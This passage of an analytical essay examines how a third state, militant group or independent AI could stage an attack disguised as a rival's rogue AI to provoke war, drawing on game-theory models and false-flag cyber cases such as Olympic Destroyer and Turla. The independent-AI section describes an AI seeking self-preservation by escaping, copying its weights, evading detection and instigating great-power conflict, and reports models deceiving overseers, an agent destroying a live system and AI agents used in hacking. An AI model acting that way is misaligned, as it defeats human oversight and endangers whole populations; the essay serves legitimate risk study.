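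Belief in an accident can even remove one reason for restraint. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, point out that deterrence needs an opponent that can weigh costs and change its behaviour. They conclude that a powerful rogue AI might be impossible to deter. If threats do not work on the AI, a struck state that fears a second attack has to disable it. The researchers also ask how escalatory a strike on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, and leave the question open. After a staged attack, such a strike could be very escalatory, because the framed state would know that it had ordered nothing and might discover that its AI had done nothing either. It would see the strike on its data centre as the first real attack of the conflict, and would have its own reason to retaliate.

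A catalyst could also gain without further violence. The framed state's allies might stop letting its uncrewed ships into their ports, or talks over the strait might collapse. The framed state would find it hard to regain trust because, according to METR's review, even the owner of an AI system struggles to show that nothing is wrong with it.

### A model of provocation

Two formal models from economics each capture part of the problem. The earlier one, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012), concerns an outsider who inflames a conflict between two countries, A and B. The countries' leaders choose simultaneously between a hawkish action, such as mobilising an army, and a dovish one, and each leader's payoff depends on both choices.

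| Leader's own choice | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| Dovish | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the leader's cost of being aggressive, which the other leader does not know. The gain from being the only aggressor is *μ*, and *d* is the harm from being peaceful when the rival is not. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be hawkish, aggression pays when

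*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p* > 0.

When *d* is larger than *μ*, leaders fear being caught out more than they hope to take advantage, and a higher *p* makes aggression more attractive. Leaders with a cost below *μ* are then always hawkish, those with a cost above *d* are always dovish, and the moderates in between do what they expect the other side to do.

The third player is an extremist in country A who wants A to be hawkish. The extremist knows how reluctant A's leader is to turn hawkish, but not how reluctant B's leader is, and can only send a public message. Both leaders take the message seriously even though everyone knows what the extremist wants. The extremist sends a provocation only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful but could turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader works this out, expects A to turn hawkish and does the same unless B's leader is very reluctant.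 A's leader expects that reaction and turns hawkish because of it.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, let *μ* be 1, *d* be 3, and each leader's cost be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5. Without an extremist, each leader is hawkish a third of the time, so both are hawkish in 11% of cases and both are peaceful in 44%. With the extremist, both are hawkish in about 18% of cases and both are peaceful in about 36%. The extremist provokes in only about one case in ten, but staying silent also does a little harm, because B's leader can then infer that A's leader is not a moderate whom a provocation could make hawkish. In this version of the model, every leader, however hawkish, would be better off without the extremist.

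Several of Baliga and Sjöström's extensions are relevant to a staged attack:

- The provocation still works if the extremist has to pay for it, for example by carrying out an act of violence, as long as the cost is not too high.
- If B's leader becomes more popular by reacting strongly, the two leaders may have no workable way to agree to ignore a provocation.
- An extremist who does not know A's leader well takes a bigger risk. Provocation is more likely to pay when tension is already high. When it is low, B may arm while A stays peaceful, which is the opposite of what the extremist wanted.

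The last result supports Pool's view that the danger lies inside an existing conflict. Baliga and Sjöström's examples come from such conflicts. They cite the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants who they say were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, a plain-language account of the research, adds the example of attacks in Iraq meant to persuade departing American troops to stay. The Israeli planners of 1954 wanted something similar from the British at Suez.

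The model resembles a catalytic attack in that an outsider changes what each side expects of the other, and the resulting fear makes both more aggressive. But it doesn't capture the disguise, because both leaders know who the extremist is and so never blame the wrong party. The extremist also wants B to stay peaceful while A is aggressive, whereas a catalyst wants both to fight. And the extremist's influence depends on inside knowledge of A's leader, which a foreign government may not have.

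The model also makes the objection about accidents more precise. With the numbers above, a leader whose cost is 2 turns hawkish only if the chance of a hawkish rival is more than a half. A strike that looks ordered pushes that chance close to certainty, but one that looks like a malfunction may leave it below a half, in which case the leader stays peaceful. The danger returns if the framed state expects retaliation and puts its forces on alert, because the struck state then sees a rival that really is preparing to fight. This all assumes that *d* is larger than *μ*. If it is smaller, as in a game of chicken, fear makes leaders back down and a hawkish extremist cannot manipulate them.

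### A model of mistaken blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) includes the uncertainty that the earlier model leaves out. A defender can misidentify the attacker, miss a real attack or see one that never happened. The paper's example of misidentification is from 1998, when the US Defense Department traced a series of intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

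The paper's model has one defender and several possible attackers, of whom at most one gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, that is imperfect evidence of who attacked. An attacker gains some private benefit from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender's payoff is *y* if it retaliates against the guilty party and *y* − 1, a loss, if it retaliates against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect only when the chance that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is a quarter, as in one of the examples, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

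In the harbour case, after the denial and the missing motive were taken into account, the chance that the rival ordered the attack was 20%, and the chance that the rival's own boats carried it out, with or without an order, was 78%. A struck state that blames its rival only for ordered attacks would hold back, while one that holds its rival responsible for whatever its machines do would just pass that threshold and retaliate. The model can't be used to decide which standard is right, because it only distinguishes between attacking and not attacking. Whether the rogue disguise can start a war may therefore depend on a rule of responsibility that the two governments have never discussed.

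The main result of Baliga and colleagues' model is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others also attack more often. An extension of the model lets one attacker imitate another. Other things being equal, the imitator prefers a state that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. Being easy to identify matters because evidence that points to such a state is especially convincing. By analogy, a catalyst would look for a state whose AI forces have a record of accidents and whose boats are distinctive.

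Better attribution can also make attacks more likely. In one example, the defender sees signs of an attack in three quarters of real attacks and in one quarter of quiet periods, and the attacker strikes 25% of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the defender suspects a false alarm and retaliates less, so the attacker strikes 33% of the time. Command credentials could have the same effect. Once everyone knows that genuine attacks usually leave them behind, their absence suggests that an attack was staged. A state planning a real strike could try to leave none, and then claim it had been framed.

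The model differs from a catalytic attack mainly in the imitator's goal. Its imitator wants to escape retaliation and does not care whether the defender hits somebody else, which is almost all a catalyst cares about. This difference reverses some of the results. In the model, a defender that is readier to retaliate suffers fewer attacks, and adding a more destructive weapon to its arsenal always improves deterrence. Against a catalyst, either change would increase the reward for a successful deception.

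The advice the same three economists drew from their work holds up better. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not. A catalyst that wants a war gains nothing if the state it attacked waits.

However, if struck states became known for sparing a rival whose AI had gone rogue, governments would have a reason to order strikes and call them malfunctions. Struck states would learn to expect this and start by assuming a higher chance that an apparent accident was ordered. Suppose they started at 80% instead of 60%, with 15% for a rogue AI and 5% for a staged attack. After the same denial, lack of motive and genuine credentials, the chance of an ordered strike would be 49%, compared with 27% under the original odds. A catalyst that imitated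 a rogue AI would then be more likely to start the war it wanted, because other states' false claims of malfunction would have made the excuse less believable.

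## Who could stage such an attack?

To stage the attack on the harbour, the neighbouring country needed boats, people to launch them, and enough knowledge of the framed state's fleet to leave convincing wreckage. It also had to want the two powers at odds badly enough to risk discovery. A militant group or an independent AI would need the same things and would find some of them harder to get.

### Third states

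Kahn's catalysts wanted to rise in the ranking of powers or to escape a war they were losing. The neighbour might settle for something short of war, such as both navies pulling their uncrewed ships out of the strait, and the rogue AI disguise is well suited to such limited aims.

States also have the best means. They can build boats, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) credits them with some of the world's most advanced and secretive hacking capabilities, large teams, and networks that let them deny involvement.

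Knowledge of the framed state's systems is harder to get, but spies already collect such material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a hacking operation consistent with Russian state espionage. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking the system apart and recovered its design, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Such files would also be useful to a forger, though nothing in the case suggests a plan to imitate the drone, and a country fighting a drone war has more obvious uses for them.

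A parts list helps an attacker build a lookalike boat, but it does not include the command credentials, which a navy can change as soon as it suspects a theft. The third party best placed to fake an attack might therefore be an ally of the framed state. An ally that bought the same boats has the manuals and may have seen the software fail, and the attacked state's investigators might not suspect it first.

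States can also obtain one another's weapons through leaks. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes how a group called the Shadow Brokers published US National Security Agency hacking tools, which then spread quickly among criminals and others. A tool that is known to have leaked is a poor way to frame its maker, because anyone could have used it. A tool stolen without its owner's knowledge would be much more useful to a catalyst.

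Exposure is what should worry a state most. Let *G* be what the catalyst gains if the deception works and *L* what it loses if the two powers find out, and let *w* and *e* be the chances of each. If the plot otherwise costs nothing, it pays only when

*wG* > *eL*.

If discovery is twenty times as bad as success is good, the attack is worthwhile only if success is more than twenty times as likely as discovery. For a small country near two hostile navies, discovery may be more than twenty times as bad. Joint punishment, such as a blockade by both navies, would further increase *L*, the loss from discovery. The Soviet proposal of 1970 would have let the superpowers threaten such punishment in advance.

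The threat of joint punishment fades the longer the plot stays secret. Two powers that learn the truth within a week are still at full strength, but after two years of war they may be too weak, or hate each other too much, to act together. If investigators had a 10% chance of exposing the plot each month, the secret would have a 53% chance of lasting six months and an 8% chance of lasting two years. A catalyst with nuclear weapons of its own could also deter punishment. A small neighbour is therefore easier to deter than a nuclear-armed power, which is also more likely to have the spies and engineers for a good forgery.

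### Non-state groups

A separatist movement might want the army occupying its region to have a bigger problem elsewhere. Militants might want a great power to attack a government they hate, and a few groups might welcome a catastrophe for its own sake. Such groups could not easily have started a nuclear war during the Cold War, because they had little chance of getting a nuclear weapon.

James Johnson argues in a Modern War Institute article that a third party could interfere with the information nuclear-armed states use to make decisions, for example by hacking early-warning radars and satellites or by spreading forged images. He concedes that hacking such systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI and autonomous systems to make it easier.

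Much of Johnson's argument concerns the victims. Modern command systems collect more data than people can check, and he says the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by the volume. Operators may trust automated analysis too readily, a habit called automation bias, and leaders with only minutes to decide rely on intuition. A forger today could therefore do more harm than an equally skilled one in 1960.

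Johnson lists drones among the technologies that help third parties, but none of his three fictional scenarios uses one. They all rely on false information.

In the first, a non-state group carries out a double-sided catalytic cyberattack. One of the two states believes that an attack is imminent and strikes first, and its innocent rival sees unprovoked aggression. The story depends on a state concluding from a hack that its rival is about to attack. Rivals hack each other constantly and, as Lohn notes, mostly keep it below the level of armed conflict. To look like the start of a war, the operation would have to do something like blind an early-warning system, which Johnson considers the hardest part for a small group. Easier operations, such as flooding social media, give a government much less reason to strike.

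Invented numbers can illustrate how much the group would gain from better hacking tools. Suppose it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting into the right systems. If it gets in, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the two states blame each other. If they do, there is a 1 in 10 chance that one of them expects an imminent attack, and a 1 in 5 chance that it then strikes first. The plot would work 1 time in 2,000. If AI raised the chance of getting in to 1 in 2, the plot would work 1 time in 200. A serious crisis that raised each of the last two chances to 1 in 2 would help slightly more than the AI, and the plot would work 1 time in 160. With both the crisis and the AI, it would work 1 time in 16.

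The second scenario takes place during a time of tension. A third party floods social media and crowdsourcing platforms with forged satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear missile launchers. The other state can't tell whether the reports are true, its military presses for action, and it strikes. This works only if the second state's own satellites and spies don't contradict the forgery. A government able to hit mobile launchers would need to track them itself, so it would rarely depend on strangers' posts. It would also have to interpret the movement as preparation for an attack, even though states also disperse their launchers in a crisis to protect them. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through a back channel.

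It is easy to publish large amounts of fake content online but harder to get people to read it. Anthropic removed one commercial network that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake accounts for posting comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of what Anthropic found drew little visible reaction from real people. Anthropic stopped the operation early, so it might have drawn more with more time. A catalyst also needs to convince far fewer people. One careless reader in high office may be enough to cause trouble, as Pakistan's defence minister showed in 2016.

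In the third scenario, the catalyst is a state that hires hackers to make a deepfake video of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike on another country. The hackers leak the video into that country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The country then attacks the framed state, which escalates because it fears losing its leaders and its chance to strike.

The video's source matters more than its quality. Intelligence officers ask where a recording came from, so even a flawless one is worth little to them if the source is unknown. Planting it in a source they already trust would take considerable skill. The video would also have to convince people as well as software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines. It also warns that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly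 through miscalculation and machine speed. An AI analyst that passed on the video with high confidence could contribute to both.

In all three scenarios the victim thinks its rival is planning a deliberate attack. A group that imitated a rogue AI would not have to persuade anyone of that, so it would avoid the weak step in the first two scenarios. But it would have to know how the framed state's machines behave, and few groups do. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. A disaffected engineer from the framed state's navy might therefore be more useful to a militant group than any AI model.

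The risk a group takes in staging such an attack depends on what it owns. A militant network without territory has little that the two powers could bomb in retaliation, though its host country may suffer instead. A company has buildings, staff and bank accounts, so one that tried to make two powers fight would have to fear discovery almost as much as a small state does. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional robotics company that has already got into trouble for striking a foreign country without permission. The company covertly hacks its own government, both to distract it and to make it more ready to fight that country. The government traces the attack and uses military force against the company.

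### Less skilled hackers with AI agents

Since Johnson wrote, AI companies have published evidence on his claim that AI lowers the threshold for complex cyber operations. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a suspected state-sponsored group that had built attack software around Claude. The software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weak points, which AI agents carried out without direct human involvement. People still had to check the output because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, the model overstated its findings and invented results.

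By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, students and a lone activist using similar methods. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the state-sponsored group had to build.

| Who | What they did with AI agents |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | Tracked 42 targets linked to European politics and got inside at least 14; took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |
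| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about fifty organisations; found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month |
| A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work |

One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so not all of these people were beginners. But Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

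*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each for how much the AI had helped and how much harm it could do. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Only 54 of the accounts used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network, though agents did so in some of the later cases.

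The rise from 33% to 56% may be partly due to better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose accounts they knew enough about to classify, so the percentages do not describe hackers in general. An AI company cannot see how people use other firms' models or models they run on their own machines.

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of one of the downloadable models, comparing its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. A group that used such a model would leave no records with an AI company. Attackers who use a company's servers can still hide behind stolen access keys, which make their activity look like the key owner's. The French-speaking activist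 ran a month-long campaign this way, but Anthropic uncovered it.

These operations fall short of framing a navy for an attack. They relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Systems that control physical machinery are harder to attack. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, finds that techniques for office networks may carry over to industrial ones, but that using them effectively takes knowledge of the particular site and process. As of August 2026, the evidence it found was strongest for attacks in which AI assists people, and weaker for AI breaking into critical infrastructure entirely by itself.

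Lohn expects that attackers could disguise an attack by directing AI to write code or run the operation the way another group would, and researchers have tested how well AI agents can imitate state hackers. But he notes that many clues would remain, including the attacker's motive, who owns the machines used, and leaders' private communications.

These changes also affect whom a struck state should suspect. Investigators could once rule out small groups when an operation was too complex for them. If more groups can now run complex operations, a framed state's claim that somebody else did it deserves more weight. An investigator who still thinks only a state could have done it will give that claim too little weight, as a catalyst would hope. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that harder-to-trace attacks may tempt more attackers and raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

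### An independent AI

An AI that no one controls might also gain from a conflict between states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could respond to AI-related threats, suggests that a very capable AI might begin a takeover by instigating a great power conflict, and that an AI might work with terrorists or hostile states to make such a conflict more likely. In the short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Clymer, an AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. Clymer calls the story a nightmare rather than a prediction.

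Both works treat the war as one step in a longer takeover. The reasoning starts from an argument by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have to find a way to stop people from turning it off. Governments can seize data centres and cut off power, but they have to cooperate if copies of the AI are running in several countries. Two governments that blame each other for forty deaths are unlikely to share server logs or shut down machines at each other's request. In wartime they might also give their own AI systems more authority and check them less.

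Most of this benefit comes from distrust, and the AI could get it without a war. Open war might make things worse for the AI, since both militaries would be on alert and might take over the data centres. An AI that people find useful could also try to bargain. Bengio and colleagues think people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI that was too weak to overpower them. They doubt such an arrangement would last as AI became more capable, so an AI might have the strongest reason to make a deal when it was least able to stage an attack.

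To act as a catalyst, an independent AI would first have to survive. Dubber and Lazar describe how an escaped military hacking agent could spread copies of itself around the world, or split one copy between many machines, so that no single shutdown would stop it. They admit that slow connections would make a scattered AI sluggish, but regard this as an engineering problem. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models managed parts of the self-copying process, such as starting copies on rented servers and stealing their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from systems with simple protections. Those models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves without help, but models were improving quickly, and today's are far more capable.

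It would also need computing power and money. In Clymer's story, U3 takes remote jobs, trades and runs scams until it has the equivalent of 10,000 top-end AI chips hidden around the world. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting that many would cost about $175 million a year, which would be hard to earn and spend without attracting attention. An attack on a harbour needs someone to build and launch boats. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI without capable robots could pay people or companies to do things for it, but each would be a possible witness.

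Concealment might be the weakest point of such an attack. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, who had the most confidence in one lead, network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. An AI that runs on those providers' machines has to send its work through them. Dubber and Lazar are less optimistic about detection, because hackers have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without anyone noticing in time.

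An independent AI might have better knowledge of the two sides than the other catalysts. In Clymer's story, copies of U3 run in the data centres of several rival countries. If two navies used versions of the same model, an AI built on it might be able to predict how both fleets would behave. An AI that had escaped from the framed state's own navy would have to forge very little, because it would already behave like the navy's software. Investigators who traced it to the framed state would be right about its origin, but wrong if they concluded that the state could call it off.

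A war could destroy the data centres, power stations and chip factories the AI depends on, though the AI could prepare for this. U3 survives in hidden industrial bases with human helpers, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* imagines an AI that researches robotics and chip manufacturing so that it can rebuild what it needs. But an AI that could rebuild modern industry would have many ways to protect itself, and would have less need to risk a war between nuclear powers. The plan makes most sense for an AI strong enough to survive the war but too weak to do without it, and that range of capability may be narrow.

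A desperate AI could fall outside that range and still take the risk, much like Kahn's desperate nations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have discovered an independent AI and that it has a 5% chance of still running in a year if it does nothing. A war would have a 75% chance of destroying the machines it needs, but if they survived, the search would stop. Starting the war would therefore raise its chance of survival from 5% to 25%. The objection about infrastructure is much stronger against a patient AI than against one that is about to be caught.

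Generous and colleagues' doubts about deterring a rogue AI apply here too, since an independent AI has no cities or citizens to lose. Exposure could still be fatal to it, though. If the two governments learned that neither had attacked the other, they would have a common enemy and good reason to search for its copies together.

AI models have already shown some of the behaviour that the argument requires. Bollinger and colleagues describe experiments in which models copied another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion or, when they seemed to think nobody was watching, deceived overseers. They also cite a study of over 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first.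 People tend to share strange conversations, so those figures do not measure how common such behaviour is.

An AI can also cause harm without seeking independence. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside systems did so during tests, and nothing public suggests that they were trying to operate independently afterwards. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an AI operating outside human control in the way they describe. There is also no public evidence that any AI has tried to set two governments against each other.

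### Comparing the three

Each catalyst could make up for what it lacks by working with another. A state could hire a militant group to help hide its own role, but the group could later reveal that role or blackmail the state. Dubber and Lazar also warn governments against giving autonomous hacking agents to proxies, who may be too careless to control them. An independent AI could work through either a state or a group, which might not know whom it was working for. The people who launched the boats might then name the wrong catalyst even in a full confession.

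For now, a third state is the most capable of the three. AI has helped small groups break into computers more than it has helped them learn how a foreign navy's software behaves, so they are better placed to stage a cyber attack than the harbour attack.

| | Third state | Non-state group | Independent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To weaken two rivals, gain a patron's help or spoil an agreement | To divert an enemy's army, provoke an attack on a hated government or cause a catastrophe | To keep the states able to shut it down from cooperating |
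| Means | Spies, engineers, shipyards and deniable networks | Growing ability to hack with AI agents; usually limited physical forces | Potentially many copies working at once; needs computing power, money and people to act for it |
| Knowledge of the framed state's systems | Good if it has stolen files, captured equipment or bought the same weapons | Usually poor without an insider | Potentially excellent if it came from the framed state or runs inside both forces |
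| Risk if exposed | Joint punishment by both powers, unless it can deter them | Small for a group with little to lose, large for a company | A joint search for its copies; threats may not deter it |
| Hardest part | Keeping the secret until the two powers can no longer punish it | Making the attack look like the framed state's own system | Surviving unnoticed, and then surviving the war |
| Public evidence | Real attempts to damage relations between other states, and theft of drone technology | Complex cyber operations by individuals and small groups, none known to have framed a state's AI | Some of the necessary abilities and behaviour, mostly in tests; no known attempt |

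## What have forged cyber attacks shown?

In two well-documented cases, hacking groups linked to Russia did part of what a catalyst would have to do by leaving traces that pointed to another country. One group forged the traces, and the other used that country's real tools. Neither group seems to have wanted a war, but investigators had to decide whether to believe the traces, just as a state under attack would. An experiment from June 2026 tested whether an AI agent can imitate a state's hackers on request.

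### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a computer worm began deleting files on machines that supported the Games. Display screens went dark, the Wi-Fi failed and the official website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers called the worm Olympic Destroyer.

In *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on its site Securelist, the Russian security company Kaspersky describes what its researchers found at a ski resort hotel near the Games. The attackers entered the hotel's network three days before the ceremony. A couple of hours before it began, they released the worm from the server that ran the resort's lifts and gates. Kaspersky thought the attackers had chosen the time and place for publicity.

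Within days, security companies had found links to three countries. The industry calls skilled and usually state-backed hackers APTs, for "advanced persistent threat", and calls one North Korean group Lazarus.

| Clue | Country it suggested | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The worm shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool of the group APT3 | China | The APT3 tool was based on a free public program |
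| It made encryption keys with a function seen only in the software of another group, APT10 | China | It was a single function, though possibly a genuine slip |
| It erased logs and backups much as the NotPetya and BadRabbit attacks had done | Russia | Security blogs had discussed the commands, and the code was different |
| A file name and a method of wiping files resembled those of a Lazarus offshoot | North Korea | Published reports had described both, so anyone could copy them |
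| A hidden record of the tools that built the program matched a Lazarus file exactly | North Korea | The record did not fit the rest of the program |

Some companies were more careful than others. The Israeli firm Intezer announced the Chinese links on 12 February. Microsoft reported that the worm used a leaked hacking tool, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, names no culprit and suggests that such a mixture of clues might itself indicate a false flag. Talos, the security research team at the networking company Cisco, reviewed the evidence later that month and found it contradictory. The team warned that when outside experts blame the wrong country, the guilty one can cite them in its denials.

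Kaspersky found the last clue in the table on 13 February, and it looked like proof that Lazarus had written the worm. Microsoft's programming tools usually write a small record into each program, listing the tools that built it. The record in the worm's file-wiping component was identical to one in a known Lazarus program and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. The researchers thought it "too good to be true" and held off on drawing a conclusion until they had compared the record with the rest of the program.

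Kaspersky's researchers explained the result in a second Securelist report, in March. The record listed a set of tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version of those tools produces. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. Less than two hours after the attack on the hotels began, the attackers built another version of the file-wiping program with a genuine record. Kaspersky believes they were in a hurry and forgot to replace it.

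Other details did not fit Lazarus. The group normally protected its hidden code with passwords of more than thirty characters, but the worm's password was "123". North Korea also had little reason to spoil a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

All this cleared North Korea without identifying the culprit. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used the same internet services as a Russian-speaking group, but wondered whether someone was trying to frame that group too.

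Other investigators were more definite. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* reports that about two weeks after the attack, anonymous American intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies. An analyst at the security company FireEye followed a chain of internet addresses from the Olympic attackers to the hacking of the 2016 American election, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*.

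In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the United States charged six officers from Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names two of them as developers of parts of the worm, and connects the attack to the decision to ban Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping. On the same day, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the unit was responsible at 95% or more, and said that it had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. An indictment is only an accusation, and the Kremlin denied the allegations, as SecurityWeek's *Russia Dismisses Hacking Allegations as ‘Russophobia’* reports.

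When the Justice Department announced the charges, its head of national security, John Demers, said that the attempt to pin the attack on North Korea had failed (*Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*). It did eventually fail, but Kaspersky took about a month to publish its proof, and a catalytic attack can work if the deception lasts just until the targeted state retaliates. CyberScoop points out that the attack came when world leaders were hoping to rebuild relations with North Korea after years of tension. A South Korean government that believed the forged traces could have abandoned that effort, though nothing public suggests that it came close.

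The forgers probably cared more about hiding than about framing anyone. Clues that point to several countries confuse investigators, which helps an attacker escape blame but would hinder one who wants the victim to blame a particular rival.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

In the second case, the attackers used another group's genuine tools. In October 2019, Britain and the United States revealed that Turla, a group they suspected of working from Russia, had broken into the systems of an Iranian espionage group and used its tools and servers against other victims. The American cybersecurity agency CISA's notice, *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), cites the security company Symantec as identifying the Iranian group as APT34, also known as OilRig.

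Symantec had published the first account, *Waterbug* (another name for Turla), in June of that year. It describes what happened to one victim in the Middle East. The Iranian group was inside the victim's network by November 2017. On 11 January 2018, a Turla tool appeared on one of the computers. The next day, a server that the Iranians were known to control sent the same computer a program for stealing passwords. An investigator who looked only at the server would have blamed Iran.

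Symantec blamed Turla because of the program itself. It was a heavily rewritten version of a public hacking tool, and Turla often rewrote such tools, while the Iranians did not. It was also disguised in a way that Symantec had seen only in Turla's software. The program had appeared just once before, in a 2017 attack on an educational institution in Britain, where a known Turla tool had delivered it. Turla had also used its own tools to break into two more of the victim's computers that day.

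Symantec doubted that Turla had planned a false flag, because a group that wanted Iran to take the blame would probably not have used its own servers and recognisable tools on the same network. Symantec could not establish the motive. Turla might have used the Iranians' access as a way in, or stumbled on their intrusion and used the chance to confuse people.

*Advisory* (2019), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with support from the US National Security Agency, shows that Turla had taken lists of the Iranians' current victims, passwords for their servers, recordings of what their operators typed, and the code needed to build some of their tools. Turla also had the secret keys needed to send the tools commands. The Iranians almost certainly did not know about the theft.

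Turla then checked internet addresses in at least 35 countries for Iranian tools already installed on other people's computers. It evidently did not know where all of them were. RFE/RL reports that the attacks would have appeared to victims to come from Iran.

The discovery also changed how analysts could interpret older evidence. In November 2017 and January 2018, the NCSC had published warnings about two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, that Turla was using. By 2019 it had concluded that both were very likely Iranian in origin. A defender who found Neuron in 2018 and relied on the earlier warnings might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion. The NCSC took almost two years to correct the record, even with access to intelligence that few investigators have.

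Kaspersky exposed the Olympic forgery in about a month, whereas Symantec published its account 17 months after the earliest use it could date of an Iranian server. Kaspersky was faster partly because the Olympic attack was conspicuous and many companies investigated it at once, while spies try to stay unnoticed. A harbour fire would get at least as much attention as the Olympic attack did. But stolen tools are also harder to expose than forged evidence, because the Iranian tools contained nothing false, while the forged record contradicted the program it was in.

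The case also suggests that genuine credentials may deserve less trust from a struck state than the harbour example gave them. That example assumed that a catalyst could obtain them only one time in twenty, but Turla obtained the equivalent keys from another country's spies without their noticing. A navy may guard its keys better, but a skilled intelligence service could still succeed more often than one time in twenty.

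### An AI told to act as five hacking groups

Earlier attackers needed expertise to copy Lazarus and an intelligence operation to steal from the Iranians. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate known groups from a written description. It concludes that individuals can now operate like state hackers, and that attribution by tradecraft is collapsing as a result.

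The researchers told one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to act as each of five groups, three from Russia, one from China, and Lazarus. One of the Russian groups was Unit 74455, whose officers the United States had charged over the Olympics attack. The instructions described each group's aims, habits and preferred methods, and came from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

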